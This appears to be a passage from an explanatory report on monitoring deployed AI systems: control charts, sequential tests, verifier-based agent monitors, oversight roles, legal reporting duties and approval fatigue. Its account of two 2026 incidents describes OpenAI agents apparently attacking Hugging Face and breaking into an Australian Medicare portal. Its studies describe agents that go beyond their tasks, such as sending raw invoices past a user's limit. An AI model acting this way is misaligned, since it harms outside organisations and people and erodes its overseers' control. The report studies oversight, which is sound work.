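| 3 | 11 | −1.5 | 4.5 |
| 4 | 16 | 3.5 | 8.0 |
| 5 | 15 | 2.5 | 10.5 |
| 6 | 18 | 5.5 | 16.0 (alarm) |

The three-sigma rule would have stayed silent on all six days.

Engineers compare charts by their average run length, the average time until an alarm. It should be long while the process is normal and short after a change. SigmaXL's *Average Run Length (ARL)* gives an average of 370 observations between false alarms for a three-sigma rule that watches for both high and low values on a normal curve. Watching only for high values would double this to about 740 on a normal curve. Small counts like the insurer's have a longer tail on the high side, so its false alarms come every 320 days on average.

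| | Single-day three-sigma rule | CUSUM (k = 2.5, h = 12.5) |
|---|---|---|
| Average time between false alarms at 2% errors | 320 days | about 4 years |
| Average delay after a rise to 3% | about 8 days | about 6 days |
| Chance of an alarm on the day of the flood (4.7% errors) | about 80% | about 33% |

The CUSUM chart detects the small, lasting rise sooner than the single-day rule and is less prone to false alarms. JMP's *CUSUM Control Charts* also recommends the method for small shifts and gradual drift. The single-day rule catches a large, sudden change, such as the flood, better. The manager can use both and accept slightly more false alarms.

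These figures are for a random audit and an error rate that stays at exactly 2% on normal days. They also depend heavily on the baseline. If a short preliminary period led to an estimate of 9 expected errors instead of 10, the CUSUM chart would give a false alarm about every eight months instead of every four years.

### Repeated checks

A test's false-alarm rate normally applies to a single check. If the manager tests each day's audit at the usual 5% level, the chance of at least one false alarm in a month is 79%. Even with the three-sigma rule, the chance of at least one within a year is 68%.

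Combining the data doesn't solve the problem if she repeats the test after each new batch. Podkopaev and Ramdas simulated this with a standard confidence bound that should fail 10% of the time. It did so at any sample size fixed in advance, but when they checked it continuously, it had soon failed at least once in more than 10% of simulations. Dividing the permitted error among all the checks avoids this but makes real changes harder to detect. *Bayes, E-values and Testing* (2026) points out that ordinary p-values and confidence intervals have the same fault when people may audit or stop a deployed system at any time.

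Tests based on e-processes remain valid however often someone looks. One way to understand them is as a series of bets against the claim that nothing is wrong. The manager starts with an imaginary $1 and bets that the error rate is 3% rather than 2%. Each audited error multiplies her money by 0.03/0.02 = 1.5, and each correct decision multiplies it by 0.97/0.98 ≈ 0.99. If the true rate is 2%, the average multiplier is

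0.02 × 1.5 + 0.98 × (0.97/0.98) = 1

so she can't expect to gain. A result called Ville's inequality then says that the probability of her money ever reaching 1/α is at most α. If she raises an alarm at $100, the chance of a false alarm is at most 1%, even if she checks after every claim forever. A day with 15 errors among 500 claims triples her money, and a day with 10 errors cuts it to 38% of its previous value.

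The guarantee makes detection slower when the change comes late. After ten ordinary days she would typically have about $0.00006 left, and would need about 13 days at a 3% error rate to reach $100. A CUSUM chart avoids this delay because S can never fall below zero. Apart from that limit, the two methods are almost the same here, since the logarithm of her money rises on days with more than about 12.3 errors and S rises on days with more than 12.5. Because of the limit, a CUSUM chart will eventually give a false alarm, so it can guarantee only a long average time between false alarms.

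Podkopaev and Ramdas's test for harmful shifts uses the same theory. It computes an upper confidence bound on the old error rate and a lower bound on the new one that stays valid when checked continuously. It raises an alarm only when the lower bound exceeds the upper bound plus the tolerated increase. In one experiment, they distorted images of handwritten digits and tested for a rise of ten percentage points in a classifier's error rate. Only moving the digits sideways was consistently harmful, though it was arguably the mildest distortion to a human eye.

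In the version of the test for gradually changing conditions, the new rate is an average over the whole time since monitoring began. If the insurer's error rate jumped to 5% after 100 days at 2%, this average would take another 50 days to reach 3%. The insurer should therefore restart the test regularly. Podkopaev and Ramdas describe a more thorough solution, which starts a new test at every time point and raises an alarm when any of these tests does.

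*Sequential Harmful Shift Detection Without Labels* (2024) extends tests for harmful shifts to systems whose correct answers are not yet known. Like any detector that works without labels, such a test would still miss a new law that changes which decisions are correct but leaves the claims themselves unchanged.

### Sequential tests for language models and agents

In *Sequential Statistical Inference for Large Language Models*, Xie (2026) argues for treating a deployed language model as an industrial process, with alarms for changes in calibration, refusals or errors in particular groups. This is complicated because users react to earlier answers, so successive conversations may depend on each other. Xie adds that after a real change, the old calibration guarantees may no longer hold and need rebuilding.

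Researchers have tested sequential methods on models and agents. *An Auditing Test To Detect Behavioral Shift in Language Models* (Richter, He and colleagues, 2024) presents a test with an adjustable tolerance that detected changes in toxicity and translation quality using hundreds of prompts. *CELEUS* (2026) uses e-processes to keep confidence intervals valid while an evaluation is still running.

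Other work monitors single runs of an agent. Sadhuka, Prinster and colleagues (2025), in *E-valuator*, started from a verifier, a model that scores each step the agent takes. After every step, their method estimates how much more likely the scores so far would be in a failing run than in a successful one:

M = probability of these scores in a failing run / probability in a successful run

If the probabilities were exact, an alarm threshold of 1/α would keep the false alarm rate below α. The method has to estimate the probabilities, so it instead sets the threshold using past runs with known outcomes. The tested version needs at least 116 successful runs to set a threshold that keeps the false alarm rate to 5%, and with fewer it never raises an alarm.

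On HotpotQA, a set of questions that require several pieces of information, they allowed up to 40% false alarms. Their method caught 78% of failing runs and falsely stopped 31% of successful ones, while the verifier's raw scores caught 84% but falsely stopped 60%. Stopping weak runs early also saved computing. On mathematics problems, the agent kept 86% of its original accuracy while using 84% of the text. The insurer could not use the HotpotQA setting, because falsely flagging 31% of its 9,800 correct daily decisions would produce more than 3,000 false alarms a day.

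A simpler rule may work about as well. Schirmer, Jazbec and colleagues (2026), in *Online Safety Monitoring for LLMs*, raise an alarm the first time a verifier's safety score falls below a single threshold. They choose the highest threshold for which

(n × R + 1) / (n + 1) ≤ ε

where n is the number of safe past runs, R is the share of them that the threshold would flag, and ε is the permitted false-alarm rate. With 200 past runs and a limit of 5%, the threshold may flag at most nine of them.

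In tests on mathematics and harmful conversations, this rule was competitive with E-valuator and raised alarms earlier, typically about halfway through a wrong solution. Sadhuka and colleagues had found that their own method was faster than a simple threshold. The studies may disagree partly because they measured speed differently. Schirmer and colleagues averaged the delay only over failures that a monitor caught, which can favour a monitor that catches mainly the obvious ones.

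The choice of signal mattered more than the choice of rule. At a false alarm rate of about 30%, a dedicated verifier caught over 90% of one model's wrong solutions, while the model's own token probabilities caught about 50%. Both methods require past runs that resemble current ones. A threshold set on ordinary claims would lose its guarantee after the flood.

A method that resembles a sequential test may lack that test's guarantees. *CUSUM-Shaped Inference-Time Monitoring and Targeted Re-Decoding for Quantized Small Language Model Reasoning* (2026) adds up signs of trouble, such as repetition and high entropy, across overlapping stretches of a small model's reasoning. The paper states that it has not proved the condition needed to control false alarms. Such a score can still be useful, but its false-alarm rate has to be measured in tests.

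### Watching many signals

A dashboard with 50 signals gives many more false alarms than a single signal. If each signal is calculated from its own 500 audited claims and uses the three-sigma rule, the dashboard will give a false alarm about once a week.

The usual remedy is to make each test about 50 times stricter, which raises the limit from 20 errors to 25. But after the error rate rises to 3%, an audit finds 25 or more errors on only 1% of days, so the average delay grows from 8 days to about 100. The delay grows much less with CUSUM charts, because they add up evidence of a lasting change from day to day. Raising h from 12.5 to 21.5 limits the 50 charts to roughly one false alarm in four years between them, and the average delay grows only from 6 days to between 9 and 10.

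Those figures are for independent signals, but the insurer's signals are not independent. A flood would change the mix of claims, the error rate and the number of complaints together, so the manager might get five alarms from one cause. She should investigate them as one event.

When many things may really be changing, she can control the share of her alarms that are false instead of trying to avoid every false one. *Multiple testing in multi-stream sequential change detection* (2025) defines the false discovery proportion at time t as

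FDP = false declarations / all declarations

and sets it to zero when there are no declarations. Two false alarms among 20 are tolerable if she is choosing which types of claim to audit next. For switching the assistant off, even one false alarm may be too many, and she should base that decision on a few signals chosen in advance.

Searching through the data creates the same problem, even without a dashboard. If she compares error rates in 50 postcodes and looks only at the worst, its rate will often look alarming by chance. She can treat that result as a lead and check it with a fresh audit of claims from the postcode.

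## Which signals each control role needs

The claims manager can order a fresh audit or switch the assistant off, but she can't retrain it or change what the company considers fair. Other people at the insurer can, and they need different signals. A control role is a position with its own responsibility, powers and time scale, and the insurer has five of them:

- Claims handlers are the frontline overseers. They decide the 800 claims a day that the assistant refers to a person, and they can correct individual decisions.
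- The claims manager is the system manager, who keeps the service as a whole within its limits.
- The developers are the designers. They choose the model, its instructions and its training.
- Senior management is the client. It commissioned the assistant and decides what it is for.
- The compliance officer checks that the company keeps to the law and to its own rules.

### Stable and adaptive modes

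*What it takes to control AI by design* (2026) proposes a systems-theory framework for keeping people in control of AI at several levels. Its premise is that people must keep learning to keep up with machines that learn. People and AI together operate in two modes, stable and adaptive, and every level needs a specific feedback loop for each mode. The insurer would therefore need ten loops if each of its five roles counts as a level.

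For the insurer, the stable mode would be an ordinary month, when the rules don't change and everyone checks whether the signals stay close to their references. The new law on slow leaks would call for the adaptive mode, because the references have to change. Suppose a handler overrides the assistant and pays for a slow leak. In December the override is probably the handler's mistake, but a run of such overrides in January shows that the assistant is out of date. The developers can then use the overrides as training examples.

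The paper applies the framework to a system that classifies text in critical applications. People oversee the system in the stable mode and use reciprocal human–machine learning in the adaptive mode. *Reciprocal Human Machine Learning (RHML)* (Schwartz, Te'Eni and Yahav, 2023) describes this as an arrangement in which the person and the machine both learn over time. The 2026 paper reports high, consistent and unbiased performance. That is encouraging, but success at one type of task can't show whether an insurer needs ten loops or could manage with four.

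*Human control of AI systems* (Tsamados, Floridi and Taddeo, 2024) compares supervisory control, in which a person watches a system and steps in, with human–machine teaming, in which the person and the system work together more closely. These two approaches roughly match the modes.

Somebody also has to decide when to change modes. If the insurer stays in the stable mode too long, handlers keep enforcing December's rule. If it switches too readily, a bad week becomes part of the new reference, as happened with the self-updating control charts when an agent slowly got worse. The manager can set the switch date in advance for the law on slow leaks, but she has to rely on her alarms when there is a flood.

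In the framework, the controls at each level must also fit the level above, in both performance and values. Suppose the developers judge an update by the total number of errors, and a new version cuts these from 200 to 180 a day. Wrongful payments fall from 150 to 100, but wrongful refusals rise from 50 to 80. At $1,000 for a wrongful payment and $5,000 for a wrongful refusal, the daily cost rises from $400,000 to $500,000. The developers would report an improvement, but senior management, which cares about the cost, would be worse off. Giving the developers the cost-weighted loss as their reference would solve this.

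This rule works only if the higher level has the right values. If senior management tolerates unfair refusals because they save money, a handler who reverses them departs from management's values but treats customers more fairly. Some signals should therefore bypass the chain of command. For example, refused customers can appeal to an outside body, and the compliance officer can report to the board rather than to the managers whose work she checks.

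### Layers of oversight

Gaube and colleagues divide oversight by what the overseer can do about a problem. Real-time oversight stops, changes or overrides a single output before it does harm. Systemic oversight involves reviewing many cases and changing the AI system or how people work with it. Compliance oversight enforces regulations and contracts. In their hospital example, a radiologist corrects the AI's report on one patient, a clinical safety officer looks for patterns across patients, and a governance committee can limit the AI to certain groups of patients.

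The insurer's handlers belong to the real-time layer and the compliance officer to the compliance layer. The manager and the developers share the systemic layer, but the manager needs to know which claims are going wrong today so that she can send them to people, while the developers need to know why they are going wrong.

Gaube and colleagues give senior management no layer of its own, though they acknowledge that wider layers, such as the law and organisational policy, also affect oversight. The gap matters for value alignment because someone has to decide what to do when the customer panels disagree. The *Control AI by design* framework covers this better because it requires every control to fit the values of the level above.

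It is safer to set a time scale for each signal separately, because the layers also don't determine how quickly a signal must arrive. Gaube and colleagues define compliance oversight as monitoring in real time, but their example is a compliance officer who uses patient reports to demand that developers retrain a model, which would take weeks or months.

People in one layer often have to pass information to another. A handler who sees the same mistake in 20 claims for garden sheds can correct all 20, but only the manager can stop the assistant from deciding such claims, and only the developers can fix the cause.

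### How one confidence signal changes its meaning

A signal can change its meaning when it moves from one user to another. Xia and colleagues track this by recording what a signal is about, what someone uses it for, where it is available, whose uncertainty it expresses and who acts on it. They follow one confidence signal through an assistant that answers employees' questions about purchasing rules. At the insurer, a claim for a damaged garden shed might go through the same stages:

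1. The model drafts a refusal and has some internal confidence in the draft. At this stage only the model uses the signal.
2. The insurer's software receives the confidence as the number 0.89. The company refers every claim below 0.95 to a person, so the software sends this one to a handler. The number still describes the draft, but it now determines what happens to the claim.
3. The handler sees a warning that the policy wording on sheds may be incomplete. The warning is about whether anyone has enough information to decide, and it expresses the uncertainty of the whole system, including the search for the right clause.
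4. At the end of the month, an audit record states that 40% of shed claims needed a handler. It concerns the conditions under which the assistant should operate, and the compliance officer can use it to ask whether the assistant should decide shed claims at all.

The handler gets the same warning whether the confidence was 0.94 or 0.30. If the average confidence of referred claims fell from 0.90 to 0.60 while their number stayed at 800 a day, neither the handlers' warnings nor the monthly record would show the fall. Xia and colleagues point out that later governance can't restore a signal lost between two pieces of software. The insurer should therefore store the original confidence value with each claim, along with the model version and the limit that applied that day.

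Xia and colleagues distinguish five uses of an uncertainty signal:

| Use | What the signal needs | Example at the insurer |
|---|---|---|
| Diagnosis | An order that puts the likeliest errors first | Choosing refusals for an extra audit |
| Runtime control | A limit that keeps its meaning, or reliable abstention | Referring claims below 0.95 |
| Adaptation across runs | Values that are comparable over time | Moving the referral limit after a month of audits |
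| Communication | A faithful presentation that people can understand | Warning a handler about missing policy wording |
| Assurance | A clear scope, a traceable origin and known coverage | Deciding whether the assistant may go on handling shed claims |

They explain what a signal needs for every use except adaptation. Adaptation presumably needs signals that are comparable over time, since nobody can sensibly adjust a limit from month to month if the scale keeps changing.

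A signal can suit one use and fail at another. Suppose a software update lowers all the assistant's confidence scores without changing their order, and 1,200 claims a day that used to score 0.96 now score 0.93. The scores are as good as before for choosing which refusals to audit. But referrals jump from 800 to 2,000 a day because those 1,200 claims now fall below the limit of 0.95, even though the assistant would make the same decisions.

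Assurance requires evidence that the assistant is well calibrated on the kinds of claims it will decide. If the developers report that the assistant is right on 98% of the decisions it makes with 98% confidence, the compliance officer still has to know which claims they tested. A figure for small claims written in fluent English doesn't justify letting the assistant decide large claims from customers writing in a second language.

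### A table of roles and signals

The table below assigns signals to the insurer's five roles. The first column gives the level of aggregation and the time scale. Each other cell gives a signal, followed by an action the person in that role can take.

| Role | Internal uncertainty | External uncertainty | Decision quality | Value alignment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claims handler: one claim, minutes to hours | Low confidence, with the reason: look up the clause or ask the customer | Notice of a new rule or unfamiliar damage: apply the rule and alert the manager | Draft decision with the full file: correct it | Refusal without a stated reason: hold the letter |
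| Claims manager: all claims by type, days to weeks | Confidence compared with audited accuracy: move the referral limit | Mix of claims and answers to fixed test claims: send one type of claim to people | Audited payments and refusals, counted separately: suspend automatic decisions | Wrongful refusals by customer group: have people check that group's refusals |
| Developers: one model version, weeks to months | Calibration of each version: recalibrate | Labelled examples of new kinds of claim: retrain | Errors sorted by cause, with files and traces: repair the cause | Paired letters and value dilemmas, before and after an update: block the update |
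| Senior management: the whole service, quarters | Share of claims that the assistant can't decide: hire handlers | Expected changes in law, weather and suppliers: change what the assistant may decide | Total cost of errors, including the cost to customers: set the limits | Separate verdicts from each customer panel: decide which values prevail |
| Compliance officer: records and incidents, days to months | Stored confidence and the limit in force: demand missing records | Dates of changes and of the company's response: require new tests | Successful appeals and incidents: reopen old decisions | Breaches of the law or the fairness standard: order a stop or notify the regulator |

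Too much aggregation can hide a short-lived problem. The flood caused 270 extra errors in one day, but a quarter has about 900,000 claims and normally 18,000 errors, so senior management's quarterly error rate would rise only from 2.00% to 2.03%. It is acceptable for the quarterly rate to barely show the flood if the manager has already seen the jump in flood claims and acted on it.

Other problems only show up in aggregate. If wrongful refusals shift towards second-language customers, the handlers are unlikely to notice, because they see only referred claims and the assistant refuses these on its own. A week of audits can reveal the shift, but it doesn't help a wrongly refused customer until someone reopens the file.

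The person who first has a signal may not be able to act on it. The compliance officer might know about the law on slow leaks months ahead, but the developers have to change the assistant. Each cell therefore also needs the name of the person who must hear about the signal next.

### When one person holds two roles

Gaube and colleagues stress the distinction between roles and individuals. The radiologist in their example uses the AI to diagnose patients, overrides its mistakes and reports suspicious patterns to others. Combining roles like this helps because the person who spots a problem can correct it without first explaining it to anyone.

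Suppose a senior handler at the insurer decides 80 referred claims a day and also helps with the daily audit. If the audit draws 500 of the day's 10,000 claims at random, it will include about four of hers. She has a reason to approve her own decisions, so a colleague should check those four.

Her two roles also need different views of the same claim. As a handler, she should see everything that may help, including late news, but when she audits the claim she should see only the original file, to avoid outcome bias. One screen can serve both roles only if it has two settings. The table shows this conflict only if the company fills it in by role and then writes the names next to the roles.

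A harder conflict arises if the manager's bonus depends on how many claims the department processes and she also chooses the alarm threshold for errors. She can meet her target by setting the threshold so high that the assistant never stops, so someone else should approve it.

Conversely, when two people share one role, each may leave the work to the other. Gaube and colleagues found this risk when they tried out a template for documenting roles, signals and interventions on four cases: hiring, air traffic control, automated insulin delivery and medical diagnosis. In the hiring case, two people were formally in charge of oversight. The researchers tested the template themselves, so the trials show that it can uncover such gaps, but not that organisations using it prevent more harm.

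### A signal that reaches nobody able to act

According to Gaube and colleagues, successful monitoring requires that the right information is available and that overseers notice it and interpret it correctly. Intervention also requires that the overseer is capable of acting, which includes having the authority, skills and willingness, and that a suitable action is feasible at the time.

Suppose that in January, twelve customers a week phone the insurer to complain that the assistant refused to pay for slow leaks. The call-centre worker notices the pattern and understands it because she has read about the new law. But she can't reopen a claim, and the complaints form's only category is "unhappy with decision". The manager could send slow-leak claims for human review, but sees only a normal number of complaints. The company therefore goes on refusing 300 valid claims a day, despite having a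 good signal of the problem.

The role table fails this test as it stands, because it has no row for the call centre. It lists only people with some power over the assistant, so it can't reveal a signal that stops with someone who has none. The insurer should also work in the other direction, starting from every place where information arrives, such as phone calls, appeals, vendor notices and public mailboxes, and following each to a person who can act. It should record the time each step takes as well:

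total delay = time to detect + time to notify + time to read + time to act

If the call-centre worker could flag the problem on the first day and the manager acted on the third, the delay would lead to about 900 wrongful refusals, compared with about 27,000 if everyone waited for the quarterly report.

### Two incidents in 2026

Two incidents involving OpenAI's agents show how long these steps can take. The first is the attack on Hugging Face on 11–13 July 2026, which Hugging Face disclosed on 16 July. According to OpenAI's *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026), the company found four days later, on 20 July, that its own agents had probably carried out the attack. OpenAI's later replay of the records showed that by then it had held the evidence for at least a week.

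In the second incident, an OpenAI agent researching medical spending for an internal test got into a statistics portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. It retrieved public and non-public files, though OpenAI found no evidence that it had seen patient records. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* reconstructs the sequence from emails and text messages that the government released to parliament. The dates are in Australian Eastern Standard Time.

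| Date in 2026 | Event | Time since the previous event |
|---|---|---|
| 19 June | The agent gains access to the portal | – |
| 12 August at the latest | OpenAI's security team documents the incident | Up to 54 days |
| 10 September | OpenAI emails Services Australia, the agency that runs the portal | About 29 days |
| 11 September | The agency's staff see the email | Almost 36 hours |
| 15 September | The agency confirms the weakness and takes the portal offline | About 4 days |
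| 19 September | The prime minister's office learns of the incident | About 4 days |

Tom's Hardware's *Australian PM says OpenAI took 84 days to email agency* counts from 18 June, the date in the United States at the time.

The longest delay came before anyone detected the incident. OpenAI had records of what the agent did but found the incident only when it searched "billions" of past runs. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI's agent got into a Medicare portal in June* (2026), a post on a blog that relays OpenAI's account, says this review came after the Hugging Face attack. Without that attack, OpenAI might have found the Medicare incident later. Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026) reports that the Australian government's systems also failed to detect the breach and that its investigation would examine why.

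OpenAI attributed the next delay, between discovery and notification, to "validating and investigating the facts", according to ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took ‘way too long’*. Checking first has some merit, since a hasty report may be wrong and waste the recipient's time. But Services Australia could have taken the portal offline as a precaution without knowing every detail, and the weakness stayed open for those 29 days. Bot Mutiny reports that OpenAI has since said it should have shared its preliminary findings sooner.

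OpenAI published its framework for reporting misaligned behaviour six days after the email. The framework puts cases that affect other organisations on a slower track for security reasons, which Tom's Hardware suggests is why the first six published reports left out the Medicare incident. It is sensible to keep a weakness from the public until someone has repaired it, but the agency that has to make the repair needs to know about it.

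The email went to a public mailbox for security tips, which staff checked once a day. The minister responsible, Katy Gallagher, said the mailbox attracted hoaxes. Staff therefore had to pick out OpenAI's warning from false alarms, much as a monitor has to pick out a real error from a daily list. Checking the mailbox every hour would have saved at most a day and a half out of nearly three months, while better detection by OpenAI or the agency could have saved up to 54 days.

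Readers interpreted the message differently. The agency's security staff rated the incident "low" in impact, and a briefing for the minister on 18 September said that it had no regulatory implications. Five days later, Prime Minister Anthony Albanese publicly expressed "extreme concern". These judgements are compatible because the security staff were assessing the damage to one portal, which held no patient records, while the prime minister was reacting to an AI agent's ability to break into a government system and to the time OpenAI had taken to report it.

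A form with a single box for "impact" can't record both judgements. Nobody had informed Australia's AI Safety Institute before 19 September, when someone from the minister's office asked whether the agency had told the institute. The agency's head of information security replied that the first priority had been handling the incident as a cybersecurity matter.

The insurer should agree on a reporting route with the vendor in advance. Their contract could name a contact at each company and require a preliminary notice within a few days of discovery, with the full explanation to follow. The notice should go to the claims manager as well as the security team, because a change that poses no security risk may still affect thousands of claims.

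### Legal duties to monitor

The European Union's AI Act turns some of these arrangements into duties for "high-risk" systems. It distinguishes providers, who develop a system or have it developed and put it on the market, from deployers, who use it in their work. As adopted in 2024, it divides the duties as follows:

- Article 14 requires providers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Gaube and colleagues describe its purpose as reducing the risks that technical safeguards leave behind.
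- Article 26 requires deployers to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. Deployers must also monitor the system, keep its automatic logs for at least six months and inform the provider of serious incidents.
- Article 72 requires providers to collect and analyse data on how the system performs throughout its lifetime, including data from deployers.
- Article 73 requires providers to report a serious incident to the authorities as soon as they have established a probable causal link, and normally within 15 days of becoming aware of it. Deaths and some other incidents have shorter deadlines.

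These duties don't apply in full yet. The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) reports that an amending law moved the high-risk duties to 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems and 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products.

The insurer's assistant may never fall under these rules, because the Act's list of high-risk uses includes risk assessment and pricing in life and health insurance but doesn't mention property claims handling. The division of duties is still a useful model. Article 26 covers much of what the handlers and the manager do, and Article 72 gives the developers a reason to ask the manager for her audit results.

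Article 73 shares a weakness with many reporting rules, in that its 15-day deadline starts only when the provider becomes aware of the incident. The Act did not govern the Medicare case, but such a deadline would have roughly halved the 29 days between OpenAI's record of the incident and its email. It would not have shortened the 54 days before that record. Only a duty to look for incidents, such as the monitoring in Article 72, could have done that.

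In the United States, the National Institute of Standards and Technology's voluntary guidance is the AI Risk Management Framework (2023), in which it advises organisations to plan how they will monitor a system after deployment, including how they will collect user reports, handle appeals and overrides, and respond to incidents. Australia may go further, since its government wants to introduce AI safety legislation in 2027. Tom's Hardware reports that the findings of the government's taskforce on the Medicare incident will inform the planned law on AI standards.

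## What people do with the signals they are shown

A signal can reach the right person and still change nothing, because that person may overlook it, misread it or decide not to act on it.

### Noticing, judging and acting

Gaube and colleagues make successful monitoring depend on the availability, detection and correct interpretation of information. The claims office could fail at each of these on the day of the flood:

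- Availability: the count of claims by postcode is in one program, complaints are in another, and audit results arrive the next day. Nobody can see that the flooded town and the extra errors belong together.
- Detection: a warning about unfamiliar damage appears in small grey type under a large "Confirm refusal" button, and a handler with 80 claims to finish doesn't see it.
- Interpretation: the manager sees complaints rise but puts this down to distress, because complaints also rose after last year's storm, when the assistant was working well.

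A handler who has understood a warning may still not act on it, for instance because every override requires a ten-minute form. The chance of correcting an error is therefore a product:

share corrected = share noticed × share of those judged correctly × share of those acted on

If handlers notice something odd in 80% of the wrong drafts they see, judge 75% of those correctly and correct 90% of the ones they judge correctly, they correct 54% of the wrong drafts. A clearer screen might help them notice more of the wrong drafts, and a shorter form might lead them to correct more of the ones they judge correctly. The number of corrections alone doesn't show which of the three steps is the problem.

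*Looks Fine to Me* (2026), a study of people working with AI agents, found that oversight could break down even when participants seemed actively engaged. Participants who detected a defect tended to spend longer on the task and to pause more often without typing. Physiological measurements varied too much between people to be a useful general sign of attention.

### Showing people the system's confidence

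A displayed confidence level affects how sure people feel. In an experiment in *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), about 200 people made decisions with advice from an AI system. On a seven-point scale, their own confidence averaged about 5.9 when the AI's certainty was high and 5.6 when it was low. The partial eta squared was 0.12, so the AI's certainty accounted for 12% of the variation that other factors left unexplained. Explaining the advice made no difference to people's confidence. On the day of the flood, the assistant's unchanged 98% confidence level would therefore probably reassure handlers about claims it gets wrong 20% of the time.

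In *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026), seeing an explanation as well as the AI's answer made participants more confident but not more accurate. They answered difficult questions in three stages and were right 37.0% of the time alone, 49.8% after seeing the AI's answer, and 48.8% after also seeing an explanation. The researchers had told them that the AI was right about 76% of the time. If that held for these questions, participants rejected a good deal of correct advice. The reported statistics imply only about 27 participants, but the gain from seeing the AI's answer was large.

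The wording of advice can also change how confident it seems without a similar change in the quality of decisions. *Referential Uncertainty in Human–AI Collaboration* (2026) compared kinds of advice about moves on a board. Participants given hedged advice made decisions about as good as those made when the board was visible, although they rated the hedged advice 24.9 points lower in confidence. Asking handlers how confident the assistant sounds would therefore be a poor way to test whether its warnings work.

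One response is to adjust the displayed figure to account for how people read probabilities. According to prospect theory, people tend to give too much weight to small probabilities and too little to large ones. *Does Calibration Affect Human Actions?* (2025) reports better decisions when a correction based on this theory was added to a calibrated model. It also describes earlier work in which people decided more accurately when the AI appeared more confident than it was. If the insurer adjusted its display, it would also have to store the original figure, because an auditor who checked only the adjusted one would find it miscalibrated.

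The usefulness of a confidence figure depends on how well it separates right answers from wrong ones. *Beyond Accuracy* (2025) shows with a mathematical model that a less accurate AI can produce better joint decisions if its confidence does this well. Suppose a handler is right on 80% of claims, whatever their type. One assistant is right on 90% and always reports 90% confidence, so the handler does best by always following it. Another is right on only 85%, but reports 97% confidence on four-fifths of the claims and 37% on the rest, and both figures are calibrated. If the handler follows it on the first group and decides the second alone, their joint accuracy is

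0.8 × 97% + 0.2 × 80% = 93.6%

The advantage shrinks if the claims that confuse the assistant also confuse the handler. It also depends on the handler using the figure sensibly, which people don't always do. *Humans incorrectly reject confident accusatory AI judgments* (2025) describes one such error in its title, and a handler could make it by wrongly rejecting the assistant's confident claim that a customer committed fraud.

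### Alarm fatigue and long watches

The cheapest policy for the insurer's monitor sends reviewers 670 alarms a day and costs $7,350, provided that they correct all 180 real errors among them. If the false alarms make reviewers careless and they correct only 80% of those errors, the cost rises to $14,550. The stricter threshold sends 243 alarms a day and costs $12,215 if reviewers stay careful. It is cheaper if the larger number of alarms under the first policy would lead reviewers to correct less than about 86% of the errors.

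The insurer would have to measure for itself how many false alarms its reviewers can tolerate. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, suggest tracking over time how often people disagree with a system, an idea they take from research on alert fatigue among clinicians. A fall in disagreement, like a fall in overrides, is only a reason to look closer.

A visible failure may make people more careful, but not for long. In the *Looks Fine to Me* experiment, some tasks contained a silent defect, one that caused no obvious failure. Participants resolved 12 of 24 such defects when the task came directly after a visible failure, but only 1 of 11 when one correct task came in between. The numbers are small, and the paper calls the evidence suggestive. If the effect is real, a warning email after an incident would do little to improve the review of the hundredth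 claim the next day.

Gaube and colleagues also point out that people are bad at staying vigilant during long periods of passive monitoring. Faas, Dargasz and colleagues (2026), in *What UI Design Can Do For "Good" Oversight Work*, add that watching a system live is boring because little happens, and that reviewing its records afterwards is also boring because they are so alike.

The manager can measure the loss of attention with planted errors. Suppose she suspects that handlers catch 90% of errors in the morning but only 70% in the afternoon. To have an 80% chance of confirming a difference that large, she needs to plant about 60 errors in the mornings and 60 in the afternoons. At ten a day across the department, this takes 12 working days. She also has to intercept every planted error that a handler misses, so that no customer gets a false refusal.

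### Approval by habit

Many AI agents pause before an important action and ask the user to approve it. People often approve without reading. In a survey of 16 people in *Options, Not Clicks* (2026), only 3 said they read such prompts carefully, and 13 used the "Always Allow" button just to make them go away. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analysed 290 reports of agents mishandling files, and the user's review played a part in 105 of them. In 80 cases the user had approved actions automatically, and in 31 the prompt was uninformative, for example because it showed a command but not its effect on the files. These reports don't show how often approval goes wrong, because people seldom report the times when nothing went wrong.

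Frequent approval is weak evidence that users trust an agent. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, suggests that users may approve out of habit, fatigue or the need to get on with the work.

Better prompts help, but many mistakes remain. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) tested actions that look harmless until someone connects them with earlier steps. In one example, a user allows an agent to send an auditor only summary totals. The agent copies the raw invoices into a file, then asks to send it to the auditor. The recipient is approved and the file name is ordinary, but sending the file would break the user's instruction.

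Eighty volunteers, 20 for each of four interfaces, judged 12 requests each, half of them unsafe.

| What the reviewer saw | Unsafe requests approved | Legitimate requests approved | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description of the action | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 s |
| The exact details of the action | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 s |
| Those details, the user's instruction and a log in time order | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 s |
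| The same facts, organised around the consequence | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 s |

Most of the improvement came from giving people more information. Organising it around the consequence may have helped further, but the 95% interval included no difference. The adjusted reduction compared with the log was 7.9 percentage points, with an interval from a reduction of 19.7 points to an increase of 3.8. When a violation depended on several linked steps, each of the fuller interfaces led to 7 unsafe approvals out of 30. Both also had higher workload scores than the short description, at about 44 compared with 27. Participants made only 12 decisions each and half the requests were unsafe, so people at work, who see many prompts and few violations, may well be less careful.

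Asking people for approval less often doesn't necessarily make them more careful either. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) had 113 people without a software background supervise an agent through a simulated day of 18 actions. Seven of these went beyond the assigned task, such as reading bank transactions or posting publicly that the user was travelling. One group decided whether to approve each action, and a second decided only on those that an AI reviewer referred to them. The third group first set a rule of "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four kinds of consequence.

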